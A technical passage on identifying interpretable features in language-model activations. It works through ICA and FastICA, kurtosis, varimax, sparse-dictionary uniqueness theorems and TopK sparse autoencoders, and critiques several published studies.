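The two sources in the earlier example push the activations along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose each source is 0 with probability 0.9 and √10 or −√10 with probability 0.05 each. Each source then has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the covariance matrix and the principal components are the same as before. Both sources are zero 81 per cent of the time, and exactly one is active 18 per cent of the time. A scatter plot of the activations would clearly show two lines of points through the origin, one along each source direction, which the covariance matrix does not capture.

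Excess kurtosis, a measure of non-Gaussianity, is the average fourth power minus 3 for a reading with mean zero and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian. Here the average fourth power of a source is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7.

In whitened coordinates, the reading along any unit direction is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1. Its average fourth power is

10w₁⁴ + 6w₁²w₂² + 10w₂⁴,

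because terms with an odd power of either source average to zero. Subtracting 3, written as 3(w₁² + w₂²)², leaves

excess kurtosis = 7(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴).

The excess kurtosis is 7 when the direction is a source, with one weight ±1 and the other zero, and it is smaller for every other direction. The whitened principal components are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, so their excess kurtosis is 7(¼ + ¼) = 3.5. This is the lowest value for any direction in the plane, so PCA's axes are the worst choice by this measure.

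Mixing more sources brings a reading closer to Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests. With n sources of this kind in equal proportions, the excess kurtosis is 7/n, or 0.07 for 100 sources.

Kurtosis does not detect every departure from a Gaussian. Suppose a source is active with probability p, takes the values 1/√p and −1/√p equally often when active, and is zero otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, which is zero at p = 1/3, although a source with only three values is not Gaussian. Comon's theorem still applies to such sources, but an algorithm needs some measure other than kurtosis to find them.

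### FastICA step by step

FastICA, which Hyvärinen published in 1999, is a common algorithm for finding the rotation.

1. Centre and whiten the activations, optionally after using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.
2. Choose a random unit vector w for each component.
3. Compute the readings u = w·x and replace w by E[x g(u)] − E[g′(u)]w, where g is a fixed nonlinear function and g′ is its derivative.
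4. Rescale each w to length 1 and make the vectors perpendicular to one another. Otherwise several could converge to the same source.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the vectors stop changing, apart from sign.
6. Return to the original coordinates. The vector C^(−1/2)w reads a source from the activations, and C^(1/2)w is the direction in which the source pushes them.

Choosing g(u) = u³ corresponds to kurtosis. If w has weight wⱼ on source j, step 3 changes that weight to κⱼwⱼ³, where κⱼ is the source's excess kurtosis. In the two-source example, this cubes both weights and multiplies the results by 7, so the larger weight quickly dominates. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0.6, w is 37 degrees from the first source, and the angle falls to 23 degrees after one iteration, 4.3 after two and 0.02 after three. If w started exactly at a principal component, it would never move, because equal weights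 stay equal. In practice, random starts and sampling noise make the weights unequal.

Step 6 produces two different vectors for each source. In the example, the first source changes the activations along (1, 0), but we recover its value by taking the dot product of the activations with (1, −0.75), since h₁ − 0.75h₂ = z₁.

Fourth powers are very sensitive to outliers. A token 50 standard deviations from the mean contributes 6.25 million to the sum of fourth powers. Many analysts therefore use log cosh u instead, to which the same token contributes about 49. In that case g is the hyperbolic tangent.

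Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, applied FastICA to Llama 3. They collected 250,000 words from text the model had generated, prompted it with "The meaning of the word" followed by each word, and recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 8. They then reduced the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions with PCA, ran FastICA and had GPT-4o name the components. The 512 components from the 70B model included more than 20 for particular languages, more than 15 for kinds of geographical object and more than 40 related to programming.

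They also note that the algorithm gives a slightly different result on every run and returns as many components as the analyst requests, up to the dimension of the data. If the analyst requests more components than there are sources, some contain only noise. The choice of vocabulary also affected the results. Their initial PCA step reintroduces a dependence on coordinates because it selects the dimensions passed to FastICA by variance.

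### Varimax and σ-PCA

Varimax, a rotation method from factor analysis, finds the rotation that maximizes the sum of the variances of the squared entries in each column of a table. In a table of whitened readings, a column with excess kurtosis κ has squared entries with variance κ + 2, so varimax maximizes total excess kurtosis. In the two-source example, this total is 14 at the true sources and 7 at the principal components. Varimax works there because the sources are independent and have positive excess kurtosis. Uniformly distributed sources have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so with two of them varimax would return the equal mixtures, where the total is least negative.

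Psychologists usually apply varimax to the weights that link factors to questionnaire items. In a network, the equivalent weights link components to neurons. Applying varimax to these weights means assuming that each source affects few neurons, which is a claim about the coordinates and not about how often sources are active.

σ-PCA keeps PCA's requirement that the directions be perpendicular. As Kanavati and colleagues explain, an ICA transformation consists of a rotation, a rescaling and a second rotation. PCA can find the first rotation, and earlier versions of nonlinear PCA could find the second, but only in whitened data. σ-PCA divides each reading by its standard deviation before applying a nonlinear function, and so learns the first rotation directly. Two perpendicular non-Gaussian sources with equal variance have no unique principal components, but σ-PCA can separate them. It also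 orders its components by variance and can reduce the number of dimensions. It cannot recover both sources in the two-source example, because their directions are 53 degrees apart.

| Method | Assumption about source directions | Assumption about sources |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated, with different variances |
| σ-PCA | Perpendicular | Independent, and non-Gaussian where variances are equal |
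| Varimax on whitened readings | Linearly independent | Independent, with positive excess kurtosis |
| ICA | Linearly independent | Independent, with at most one Gaussian |

### ICA Lens

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the largest test of ICA on language models so far. Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to one million residual-stream activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They argue that earlier work underestimated ICA partly because standard implementations often fail to converge on these activations.

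Their first change was to divide every activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. This reduces the influence of extreme tokens. It also removes non-Gaussianity that comes from variation in scale rather than from the sources. Such variation would give even Gaussian vectors positive excess kurtosis in every direction. But the division makes independent sources dependent, because it divides them all by the same number, which depends on all of them. It also makes the result depend on the coordinates again, because stretching one coordinate changes the lengths.

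Their second change relaxed the convergence test. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only if every component turns by less than about 0.8 degrees per iteration, which corresponds to a threshold of 10⁻⁴. When a layer failed this test, Liu and Han accepted it if 95 per cent of its components passed, and flagged the other components as unstable. If fewer passed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

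The number of GPT-2's 12 layers that converged was as follows:

| Activations per layer | All components, raw | All components, normalized | At least 95%, raw | At least 95%, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With one million normalized activations, eight layers converged fully, two converged partly, and the remaining two failed both tests. As a result, some layers in the three models ended up with fewer components than dimensions.

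Convergence is weak evidence that ICA has found sources. ICA converged on nine layers with only 1,000 activations, yet a layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. In a sample that small, ICA can find directions that look strongly non-Gaussian even in pure Gaussian noise. After whitening 1,000 Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, the direction of any one vector has a sample excess kurtosis of nearly 600, because that vector accounts for most of the variance along it. With a million vectors, the same effect adds only about 0.6 to the kurtosis.

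Liu and Han have since released other fits in which every layer has the full number of components. According to the model card *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, the GPT-2 fit used 5.47 million tokens and 20 iterations per layer, whereas the earlier run on one million normalized activations averaged about 228 iterations. The card *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 50 iterations for each of 26 layers. Neither card reports whether the fits converged, so the components may not have settled even though every layer has a full set.

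### Labels for the components

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model and had expert annotators label whichever side of each component, positive or negative, had the strongest score. The annotators wrote prompts that should activate the component, along with matched prompts that should not, and revised the label until it predicted the result. They labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and found no clear pattern in the other 8.

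One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 at a token in a sentence about a dragon and a "jungler". It scored 0.2 in a sentence with the same structure about dinner and an announcement. A second expert wrote new prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 supported and the other 6 partly supported.

This is better evidence than naming a component from its top-scoring texts, because the labels had to predict scores on new sentences. The main weakness is that there was no control, such as the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues included. The second expert also saw the first label before testing it.

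The failures fit the theory well. Only 10 of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators rated six of these unclear and three low-confidence, and gave only one a high-confidence label. ICA can barely distinguish components that are close to Gaussian from rotated versions of each other, so they should be hard to label.

High kurtosis also favours properties that depend on little context. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens the model needed for a component to become active again at a given token. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models). Over a third of the sampled components responded mainly to particular words. A broad property such as formal tone, present in a large share of tokens, could be important to the model and still have low kurtosis.

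### ICA against PCA and sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han also ran two tests from *SAEBench* (2025), which evaluates SAEs on eight metrics. The first, sparse probing, selects the k components that best separate one class of text from others, trains a linear classifier on those alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. ICA's accuracy, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, was consistently higher than PCA's and competitive with that of public SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Liu and Han plot these results without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

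The comparison with PCA comes close to isolating the effect of the rotation. When ICA keeps as many components as dimensions, its readings are a rotation of the whitened PCA readings and contain the same information, so an advantage at small k must come largely from the choice of axes. The AlexNet experiments did not isolate the effect of the axes in this way.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the N components most associated with a class and checks whether this affects a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than public SAEs at small and medium N, but at larger N the SAEs caught up and in some cases overtook it. The project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, reports that ICA caused more unintended change at N = 500. This test counts each ICA component as two, one for each sign, so 500 is 11 per cent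 of the 4,608 available for Gemma at full width, but only about 3 per cent of an SAE with 16,000 atoms. Liu and Han caution that this metric can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

ICA and SAEs found some of the same directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component with the closest SAE atom in the same layer. For the sampled Gemma components, the cosine similarity of these matches ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. The lowest value is about what we would expect from the closest of 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, but the median is far above it. Since both methods look for selective directions, their agreement suggests that such directions exist in the activations, but it does not establish that they are independent sources.

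### Dependent features

Liu and Han do not test whether the components are independent, and features of text often are not. For example, features for French text and accented letters tend to occur together, as do features for legal text and courts. If two sources are correlated, ICA cannot recover both, because whitening forces its components to be uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the vectors that extract the two sources are 60 degrees apart in whitened coordinates, while ICA's are 90 degrees apart, so at least one of ICA's vectors is off by 15 degrees or more.

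Dependent sources can make ICA find the wrong directions even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose two features are active only in computer code, which makes up 10 per cent of the texts. Outside code both sources are 0, and within it each is √10 or −√10, with independent signs. The sources are uncorrelated, and each has an excess kurtosis of 7. Their mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is 0 with probability 0.95 and √20 or −√20 with probability 0.025 each. Its average fourth power is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so its excess kurtosis is 17, higher than that of either source.

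Maximizing kurtosis would therefore return the sum and the difference of the sources, as PCA does in the two-source example. With enough data, every run would give the same wrong answer. Using log cosh would not help, because the mixtures are further from Gaussian than the sources by that measure as well.

Analysts can check for this problem by averaging s₁²s₂², the product of two components' squared readings. The average is 1 for independent components. In the code example it is 0, because the sum is zero whenever the difference is nonzero. A value far from 1 shows that the components are dependent, but it doesn't show which directions would be correct.

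### More sources than dimensions

ICA with a square rotation returns at most d components in d dimensions. Under superposition there are more than d sources, so ICA must miss some of them and may not find any.

Take three independent sources with the same distribution as in the two-source example, pushing along unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. After whitening, the reading along a direction at angle θ has excess kurtosis

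7 × (4/9) × [cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ − 240°)].

The bracket equals 9/8 for every θ, so the excess kurtosis is 3.5 in every direction. The activations are clearly non-Gaussian, and a scatter plot would show three lines, but kurtosis can't distinguish one direction from another. Another measure of non-Gaussianity might be higher in some directions, but ICA would still return only two, perpendicular after whitening. Dictionaries with more elements than the space has dimensions avoid this limit by relying on sparsity.

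### Non-Gaussian directions that are not sources

Maximizing non-Gaussianity finds the sources if the assumptions hold, but other structure, such as massive activations, can also make a direction non-Gaussian. In the earlier case of 128-token texts whose first token lies far from the rest, the direction that separates the first token has an excess kurtosis of about 123, higher than that of most components in Liu and Han's sample. Dividing each activation vector by its length does not necessarily remove this effect, because the first tokens can still point in a direction of their own. The released Gemma fit leaves the start-of-text marker out of the sample, which removes one likely cause.

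Two clusters of similar size also produce a non-Gaussian direction, but with negative excess kurtosis. In the equal mixture of prose and code, for instance, many separate features could contribute to the direction between the two means.

### Independent subspaces

A weaker assumption is that the sources form independent groups, but sources within a group may depend on each other. The aim is then to recover each group's subspace. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) credits Cardoso with pioneering this extension of ICA for applications where full independence is too restrictive.

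The two code features could form one such group. Their independence from the other sources can determine the plane they span, but not the axes within it, because any invertible mixture of the two features is just as independent of the other sources. An analyst could look for the plane by running ordinary ICA and grouping components whose squared readings are dependent. Results about the plane would then hold even though ICA had chosen the wrong axes within it.

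The usefulness of this approach depends on which features depend on one another in text. If the dependence is mainly within small groups of features, the subspaces will be small enough to interpret. If topic, language and genre link nearly all the features, the only independent subspace may be the whole activation space.

### Nonlinear mixing

Comon's theorem requires the activations to be a weighted sum of the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources are not unique if they can produce the activations through any invertible function. This is because sources with continuous distributions can each be transformed invertibly into a standard Gaussian, and independent standard Gaussians remain independent under any rotation.

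An increasing function can turn any source with a continuous distribution into a standard Gaussian by replacing each value with the Gaussian value of the same rank. If we apply such a function to each of two independent sources and then rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the two new variables are also independent, because rotating independent standard Gaussians gives independent standard Gaussians. Yet each new variable is a mixture of both original sources. Every step is invertible, so an invertible function also connects the new variables to the activations.

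The original sources can be arbitrarily far from Gaussian, because the first step makes them Gaussian. Independence alone therefore cannot identify sources mixed by an unrestricted nonlinear function, so a nonlinear method needs either limits on the function or additional data.

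## When a sparse dictionary is unique

ICA needs independent sources and returns at most one component per dimension. A sparse dictionary avoids both limits by assuming instead that only a few sources are active at once. The model is

h = Dz, where z has at most k non-zero entries.

The K columns of D, called atoms, each have length 1, and K can be larger than d, the dimension of h. A code is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries, and its support is the set of atoms it uses.

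### Why sparsity rules out rotations

In the sparse two-source example, each source is active in 10 per cent of texts, so the source directions need 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20 non-zero coefficients per text on average. Apart from scale, the readings along the principal components are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Exactly one source is active in 18 per cent of texts, and both readings are then non-zero. Both sources are active in 1 per cent of texts, and because they then have equal size, either the sum or the difference is zero. The principal components therefore need 0.18 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.37 non-zero coefficients per text on average. Both bases reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the source basis uses about half as many non-zero coefficients.

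When k sources are active, the activation vector lies in the k-dimensional subspace that their directions span, which is a line when k = 1. Rotated axes don't line up with these subspaces, so they need more nonzero coefficients to represent the same vectors.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a general version for square matrices. If an invertible matrix turns every k-sparse vector into a k-sparse vector, and k is smaller than the number of dimensions, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. A rotation with this property can therefore only reorder axes and flip signs. When k equals the number of dimensions, the sparsity limit doesn't rule out any basis, since every basis can represent any vector.

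### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Even an analyst who knows the dictionary may be unable to tell which atoms produced an activation vector. Take these five atoms in four dimensions:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0).

The activation vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is both the sum of the first two atoms and 1.41 times the fifth. If the first atom stood for French, the second for law and the fifth for French law, we could not tell from the activations which description was right.

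The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The five-atom dictionary has spark 3, because its first, second and fifth atoms are dependent and no two atoms are. Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different k-sparse codes z and z′ gave the same activation vector, D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of 2k or fewer atoms would be dependent, and the spark would be at most 2k. The five-atom dictionary meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

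In d dimensions any d + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark cannot exceed d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum, and their codes are then unique for every k up to d/2. Trained dictionaries often contain opposite atoms and can have a much lower spark, which is 2 if any pair is exactly opposite. Requiring codes to be non-negative removes the ambiguity from such a pair for k = 1, but not for k = 2, because 3 times an atom equals 5 times that atom plus 2 times its opposite.

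Deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries. Mutual coherence, written μ, is easy to compute instead. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. Suppose s atoms are dependent, so that some weighted sum of them is zero, and take the dot product of this sum with the atom that has the largest weight. The other s − 1 terms must cancel that atom's own term, and each is at most μ times as large. Hence (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

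μ(2k − 1) < 1.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition as μ(k − 1) < 1, which is too weak to guarantee uniqueness. The five-atom dictionary has coherence μ = 0.71, so it meets this condition at k = 2, but its codes are ambiguous.

Coherence is a very conservative test. With 16,384 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, μ would be about 0.09, which guarantees unique codes only up to about k = 6, whereas the spark of the same dictionary guarantees them up to k = 2,048. Even the lowest coherence possible for that many atoms, about 0.0135, would guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 37.

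Noise requires something stronger than spark. Change the fifth atom above to (0.71, 0.71, 0.01, 0.01), and the spark rises to 5, so 2-sparse codes become unique. But the two descriptions of (1, 1, 0, 0) now give activation vectors only 0.02 apart, and a little noise would hide the difference. The restricted isometry property excludes such near-collisions. It requires that, for some δ below 1 and every 2k-sparse vector v,

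(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

If two k-sparse codes differ by v, their activation vectors are at least √(1 − δ)‖v‖ apart. The property therefore implies the spark condition and limits how much a small error in h can change the code.

### Unique dictionaries

In interpretability work the dictionary is unknown too, and has to be inferred from the activation vectors. Hillar and Sommer proved that this is possible in principle. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this theorem to SAEs in the following form. Let C(K, k) be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of K. There is a set of k·C(K, k)² k-sparse codes, called a witness set, such that if two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activation vectors with k-sparse codes, they are the same up to the order and scale of their atoms.

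Hillar and Sommer's original theorem is stronger, because it requires the spark condition only of the dictionary that generated the data. The proof has four steps:

1. For each of the C(K, k) possible supports, choose k·C(K, k) codes such that any k of them are linearly independent.
2. Suppose another dictionary B also fits with k-sparse codes. The activation vectors from one support of D are spread over at most C(K, k) supports of B, so at least k of them must share a support of B.
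3. Those k activation vectors span the whole k-dimensional subspace of D's support. They also lie in the subspace of B's support, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.
4. Every subspace that k atoms of D span is therefore also the span of k atoms of B. Intersecting subspaces whose supports differ in one atom gives subspaces of k − 1 dimensions. Repeating this eventually leaves lines, and each line contains one atom of D and one of B.

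For K = 16 atoms and k = 3, C(K, k) is 560, so the witness set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. For K = 4,096 and k = 40, it has about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes, far more than any real dataset could contain. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. When k = 1, for instance, one activation vector per atom is enough. Hillar and Sommer also show that, for a fixed dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, k + 1 random codes per support suffice with probability one. The theorem in Garfinkle and Hillar's *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) requires codes from only K well-chosen supports and allows a small amount of noise.

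| Codes | Sufficient number | K = 16, k = 3 | K = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, no noise | k·C(K, k)² | 940,800 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Constructed, small noise allowed | K(k − 1)·C(K, k) + K | 17,936 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Random, no noise | (k + 1)·C(K, k) | 2,240 | 10⁹⁸ |

The random-code result cuts the requirement for the small dictionary by a factor of 420, but the requirement for the large one is still impossible to meet. Nobody has shown how many activation vectors are necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations on small problems, the probability of success came close to one at a small fraction of their bound. So the impossible numbers in the last column mean only that these theorems don't establish that a particular SAE's dictionary is unique, not that large dictionaries are unidentifiable.

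### Noise, missing combinations and extra atoms

With noise, recovery is approximate. Garfinkle and Hillar show that if another dictionary reproduces every activation vector to within ε, and ε is below a threshold, then its atoms lie within a constant times ε of the true ones. The constant depends on the dictionary and the codes, and computing it is infeasible in general. Delisle and Tan's comparison with PCA showed that SAEs on language models leave large errors, so there is little reason to assume that these errors fall below the threshold.

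Garfinkle and Hillar also show that a dictionary can be identifiable even if some of its codes are not. Their example has six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate axes e₁ to e₅, and a sixth atom v along e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Leaving v at its natural length,

v − e₅ = e₁ + e₃,

so a 2-sparse code that uses atoms 5 and 6 has an alternative that uses atoms 1 and 3. The spark condition fails for k = 2. Suppose, however, that the only pairs that occur in the data are neighbours when the six atoms stand in a circle: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on round to 6 and 1. Atoms 1 and 3 then never occur together without others, and the data determine all six atoms. The combinations that occur in text can therefore matter more than the worst combination the dictionary allows.

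An analyst also has to choose the number of atoms without knowing K. Some upper limit is necessary, because a dictionary with one atom for every activation vector fits perfectly with k = 1. Suppose there are 16 true atoms and k = 3, with the supports arranged so that each atom belongs to three of them. With enough data, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees that an exact dictionary of 18 atoms contains at least 12 of the true ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary of 24 atoms contains any.

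### Features that always occur together

Garfinkle and Hillar also require that, for every atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. This condition fails if one feature never appears without a particular other feature.

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), are always active together, and have strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2. Every activation vector then needs both atoms. But any other two linearly independent directions in the plane also rebuild every activation vector with two coefficients, so counting non-zero coefficients can't identify the true pair. More data would not help unless it included texts in which one feature appeared alone. If the strengths always had the same ratio, a single atom along the combined direction would be sparser than the true pair.

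In this case, an SAE that penalizes the sum of the coefficients gets a lower penalty with the wrong atoms than with the true ones. All the activation vectors lie between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), so unit atoms along those two directions reconstruct every vector exactly with non-negative coefficients. These coefficients add up to 25 per cent less than those of the true atoms. At (1.5, 1.5), for example, the sum falls from 3 to 2.24. Each new atom mixes both features, so the trained dictionary would be wrong even with perfect optimization and unlimited data.

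Like ICA, the sparsest dictionary gives the wrong directions for the two features that are active only in computer code. Within code, their activations always have the same magnitude, so either their sum or their difference is zero. Each piece of code therefore takes two nonzero coefficients with the true directions but only one with the sum and difference of those directions.

Correlation between features does not by itself make a sparse dictionary non-unique. Features for French and for accented letters may usually occur together, but the theorems still apply if each also appears without the other in enough varied combinations. This gives sparse dictionaries an advantage over ICA, which can't recover correlated sources exactly.

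### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Recovery theorems assume that sparse sources generated the activations. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) drops this assumption and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. The atoms have unit length, the codes are non-negative, and both are chosen to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

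Dorrell's main condition is simple for two atoms at an angle θ. Let m be the average coefficient of the second atom, and suppose this coefficient is zero for some inputs. Among the inputs for which the first atom is inactive, the second atom's coefficient must be at or below m(1 − cos θ) for some and at or above it for others. Otherwise a small change to the codes and atoms would lower the loss.

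If the second atom is active only when the first is, its coefficient is zero whenever the first is inactive. The condition then requires m(1 − cos θ) = 0, so θ = 0 and the two atoms coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain one atom for a general concept and a different atom that is active only when that concept is present.

This explains feature splitting in SAEs. An atom of a small SAE may respond to all text in base64, an encoding that represents data as letters and digits. A larger SAE may replace it with separate atoms for letters in base64, digits in base64 and so on. Dorrell's condition shows that the dictionary would split the concept even if the network represented it at both the general and specific levels, so splitting doesn't show that the network lacks a general representation of base64. In a related effect, absorption, a specific atom replaces a general atom on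 some inputs, so the general atom is inactive where it should be active.

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition because, in any pair, each feature takes its full range of values while the other is inactive. Mutually exclusive categories also satisfy it if each is inactive at least half the time. These results concern local optima, so passing the test doesn't show that an atom is a source of the activations.

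Dorrell also considers the limit of a growing dictionary, where every distinct direction in the data gets its own atom, though this would take more atoms than any real SAE has. Splitting therefore has no natural size at which it must stop, and the chosen width partly determines what the atoms mean. Real SAEs satisfied Dorrell's conditions on their training dataset but failed them increasingly on datasets less similar to it, so a dictionary that is optimal for one collection of texts may not be optimal for another.

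### The round-trip argument for TopK autoencoders

The codes of a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries, are k-sparse by construction, and Song and colleagues argue that training also leads to a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. They call the key step the round-trip property. If E is the encoder, decoding any k-sparse code f and encoding the result must return the same code:

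E(Df) = f.

The spark condition follows because the encoder returns only one code for each activation vector. If two k-sparse codes f and f′ gave the same vector, the encoder would have to return both, so f and f′ must be equal.

Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property by assuming that the SAE reconstructs every training vector perfectly and that every k-sparse code is the encoding of some training vector. For any k-sparse code f, some training vector h therefore satisfies E(h) = f. Perfect reconstruction gives Df = h, and encoding both sides gives E(Df) = E(h) = f.

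Training does not guarantee either premise. It reduces the reconstruction error, but not to zero, and a finite dataset can't contain infinitely many possible codes. Song and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and propose using diverse training data as an approximation.

There is a more basic difficulty, which better training could not fix. When k is at least 2 and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, no TopK encoder built on a linear map has the round-trip property. Suppose a code has value a on atom i and value b on atom j. The encoder's output for atom i is a linear reading w of the activation vector plus a bias, so the property requires

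w·(a dᵢ + b dⱼ) + bias = a

for all non-zero a and b. This is possible only if w·dᵢ = 1, w·dⱼ = 0 and the bias is zero. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of atoms gives WD = I, where W holds one reading vector per row and I is the K × K identity matrix. But WD has rank at most d, and I has rank K, so K cannot exceed d.

Song and colleagues use an even stricter version for their proof, in which the encoder's reading vectors are the atoms themselves, so all the atoms must be perpendicular. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are not perpendicular, and with them the code (1, 1) gives the activation vector (1.6, 0.8). The dot product of this vector with each atom is 1.6, so the encoder returns (1.6, 1.6) instead of (1, 1).

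An approximate version of the argument still works. Suppose the round trip changes every k-sparse code by at most a fraction ε of its length. If the spark condition failed, two non-zero k-sparse codes f and f′ with no atoms in common would give the same activation vector. The encoder returns only one code for that vector, and this code would have to be within ε‖f‖ of f and within ε‖f′‖ of f′, so f and f′ could be at most ε(‖f‖ + ‖f′‖) apart. But codes with no atoms in common are at least (‖f‖ + ‖f′‖)/√2 apart, which is a contradiction when ε is below 1/√2 (about 0.71). The spark condition therefore follows even if the encoder is quite inaccurate, but the error bound must hold for every combination of k atoms, including combinations that never occur in the data.

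Even then, the uniqueness theorem would require exact reconstruction. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK SAEs came close to the true dictionary without it. The test used 50,000 activation vectors generated from 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, with k = 3. That is an average of 89 vectors for each of the 560 supports, and the random-code theorem requires only four. The true dictionary was therefore almost certainly the only exact solution. A TopK SAE with the true dictionary could not reach zero error, because the true code is the only 3-sparse code that reconstructs an activation vector exactly, and the encoder can't return all of the true codes. The TopK SAEs nevertheless matched the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97. Standard SAEs, which penalize the sum of the coefficients, reached 0.63.

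TopK SAEs do not always recover the dictionary so well. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 activation vectors from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with k = 5 and some atoms much more common than others. The spark condition holds for such atoms with high probability, but ordinary TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. A variant that learns its atoms in a fixed order reached 0.81 and had less than a third of the reconstruction error. The ordinary SAE could have represented the variant's solution, so its training had stopped at a worse solution.

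### What theorems about sparse autoencoders establish

Some theorems analyse the SAE itself, including its restricted encoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, consider independent, non-negative features that are each zero with probability S. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, and its only loss is reconstruction error. They show that the true dictionary minimizes this loss as S approaches 1, provided no two of its atoms have a positive dot product. If the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as there are features, this solution is unique up to order.

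Intuitively, when features are extremely rare, nearly every nonzero activation vector has only one active feature. Reading along that feature's atom then gives the feature's exact strength. The readings along the other atoms are zero or negative, and the SAE sets them to zero.

Language models are far from these conditions. If an average of 0.1 features were active per token, about 5 per cent of the tokens with any active feature would have more than one. SAEs for language models typically use dozens of atoms per token. The condition on dot products is also restrictive, since a space of d dimensions can contain at most 2d directions with no positive dot products between them, and many SAEs have more than 2d atoms.

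Cui and colleagues show with small examples how recovery fails when several features are active. In one, the features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which gives the activation vector (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it recovers the strongest feature at a fifth of its true value and misses the third entirely. In another, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

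In both examples the SAE's dictionary is exactly right and only its codes are wrong. The activation vector doesn't contain enough information to determine the true strengths. In the first example, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same vector, so no encoder could have recovered the originals from it. These cases therefore show a limit of superposition with too many active features as well as a limit of SAEs. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features. This can change which solution training finds, but it can't restore the missing information.

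*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that an SAE training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers all the features when the activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of them and further conditions on the statistical model hold. The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions. Each unit of an SAE has a bias that sets how strong its input must be before it becomes active. The algorithm adjusts these biases during training so that units are active rarely enough to keep the code sparse, without becoming permanently inactive.

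Such a guarantee is more useful than a proof that the best solution is unique, because an algorithm may never find the best solution. It still depends on the assumed model, which nobody can verify directly for a language model. The algorithm tested on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters is also a modified version that adapts biases in groups.

### Combining linear identifiability with sparse coding

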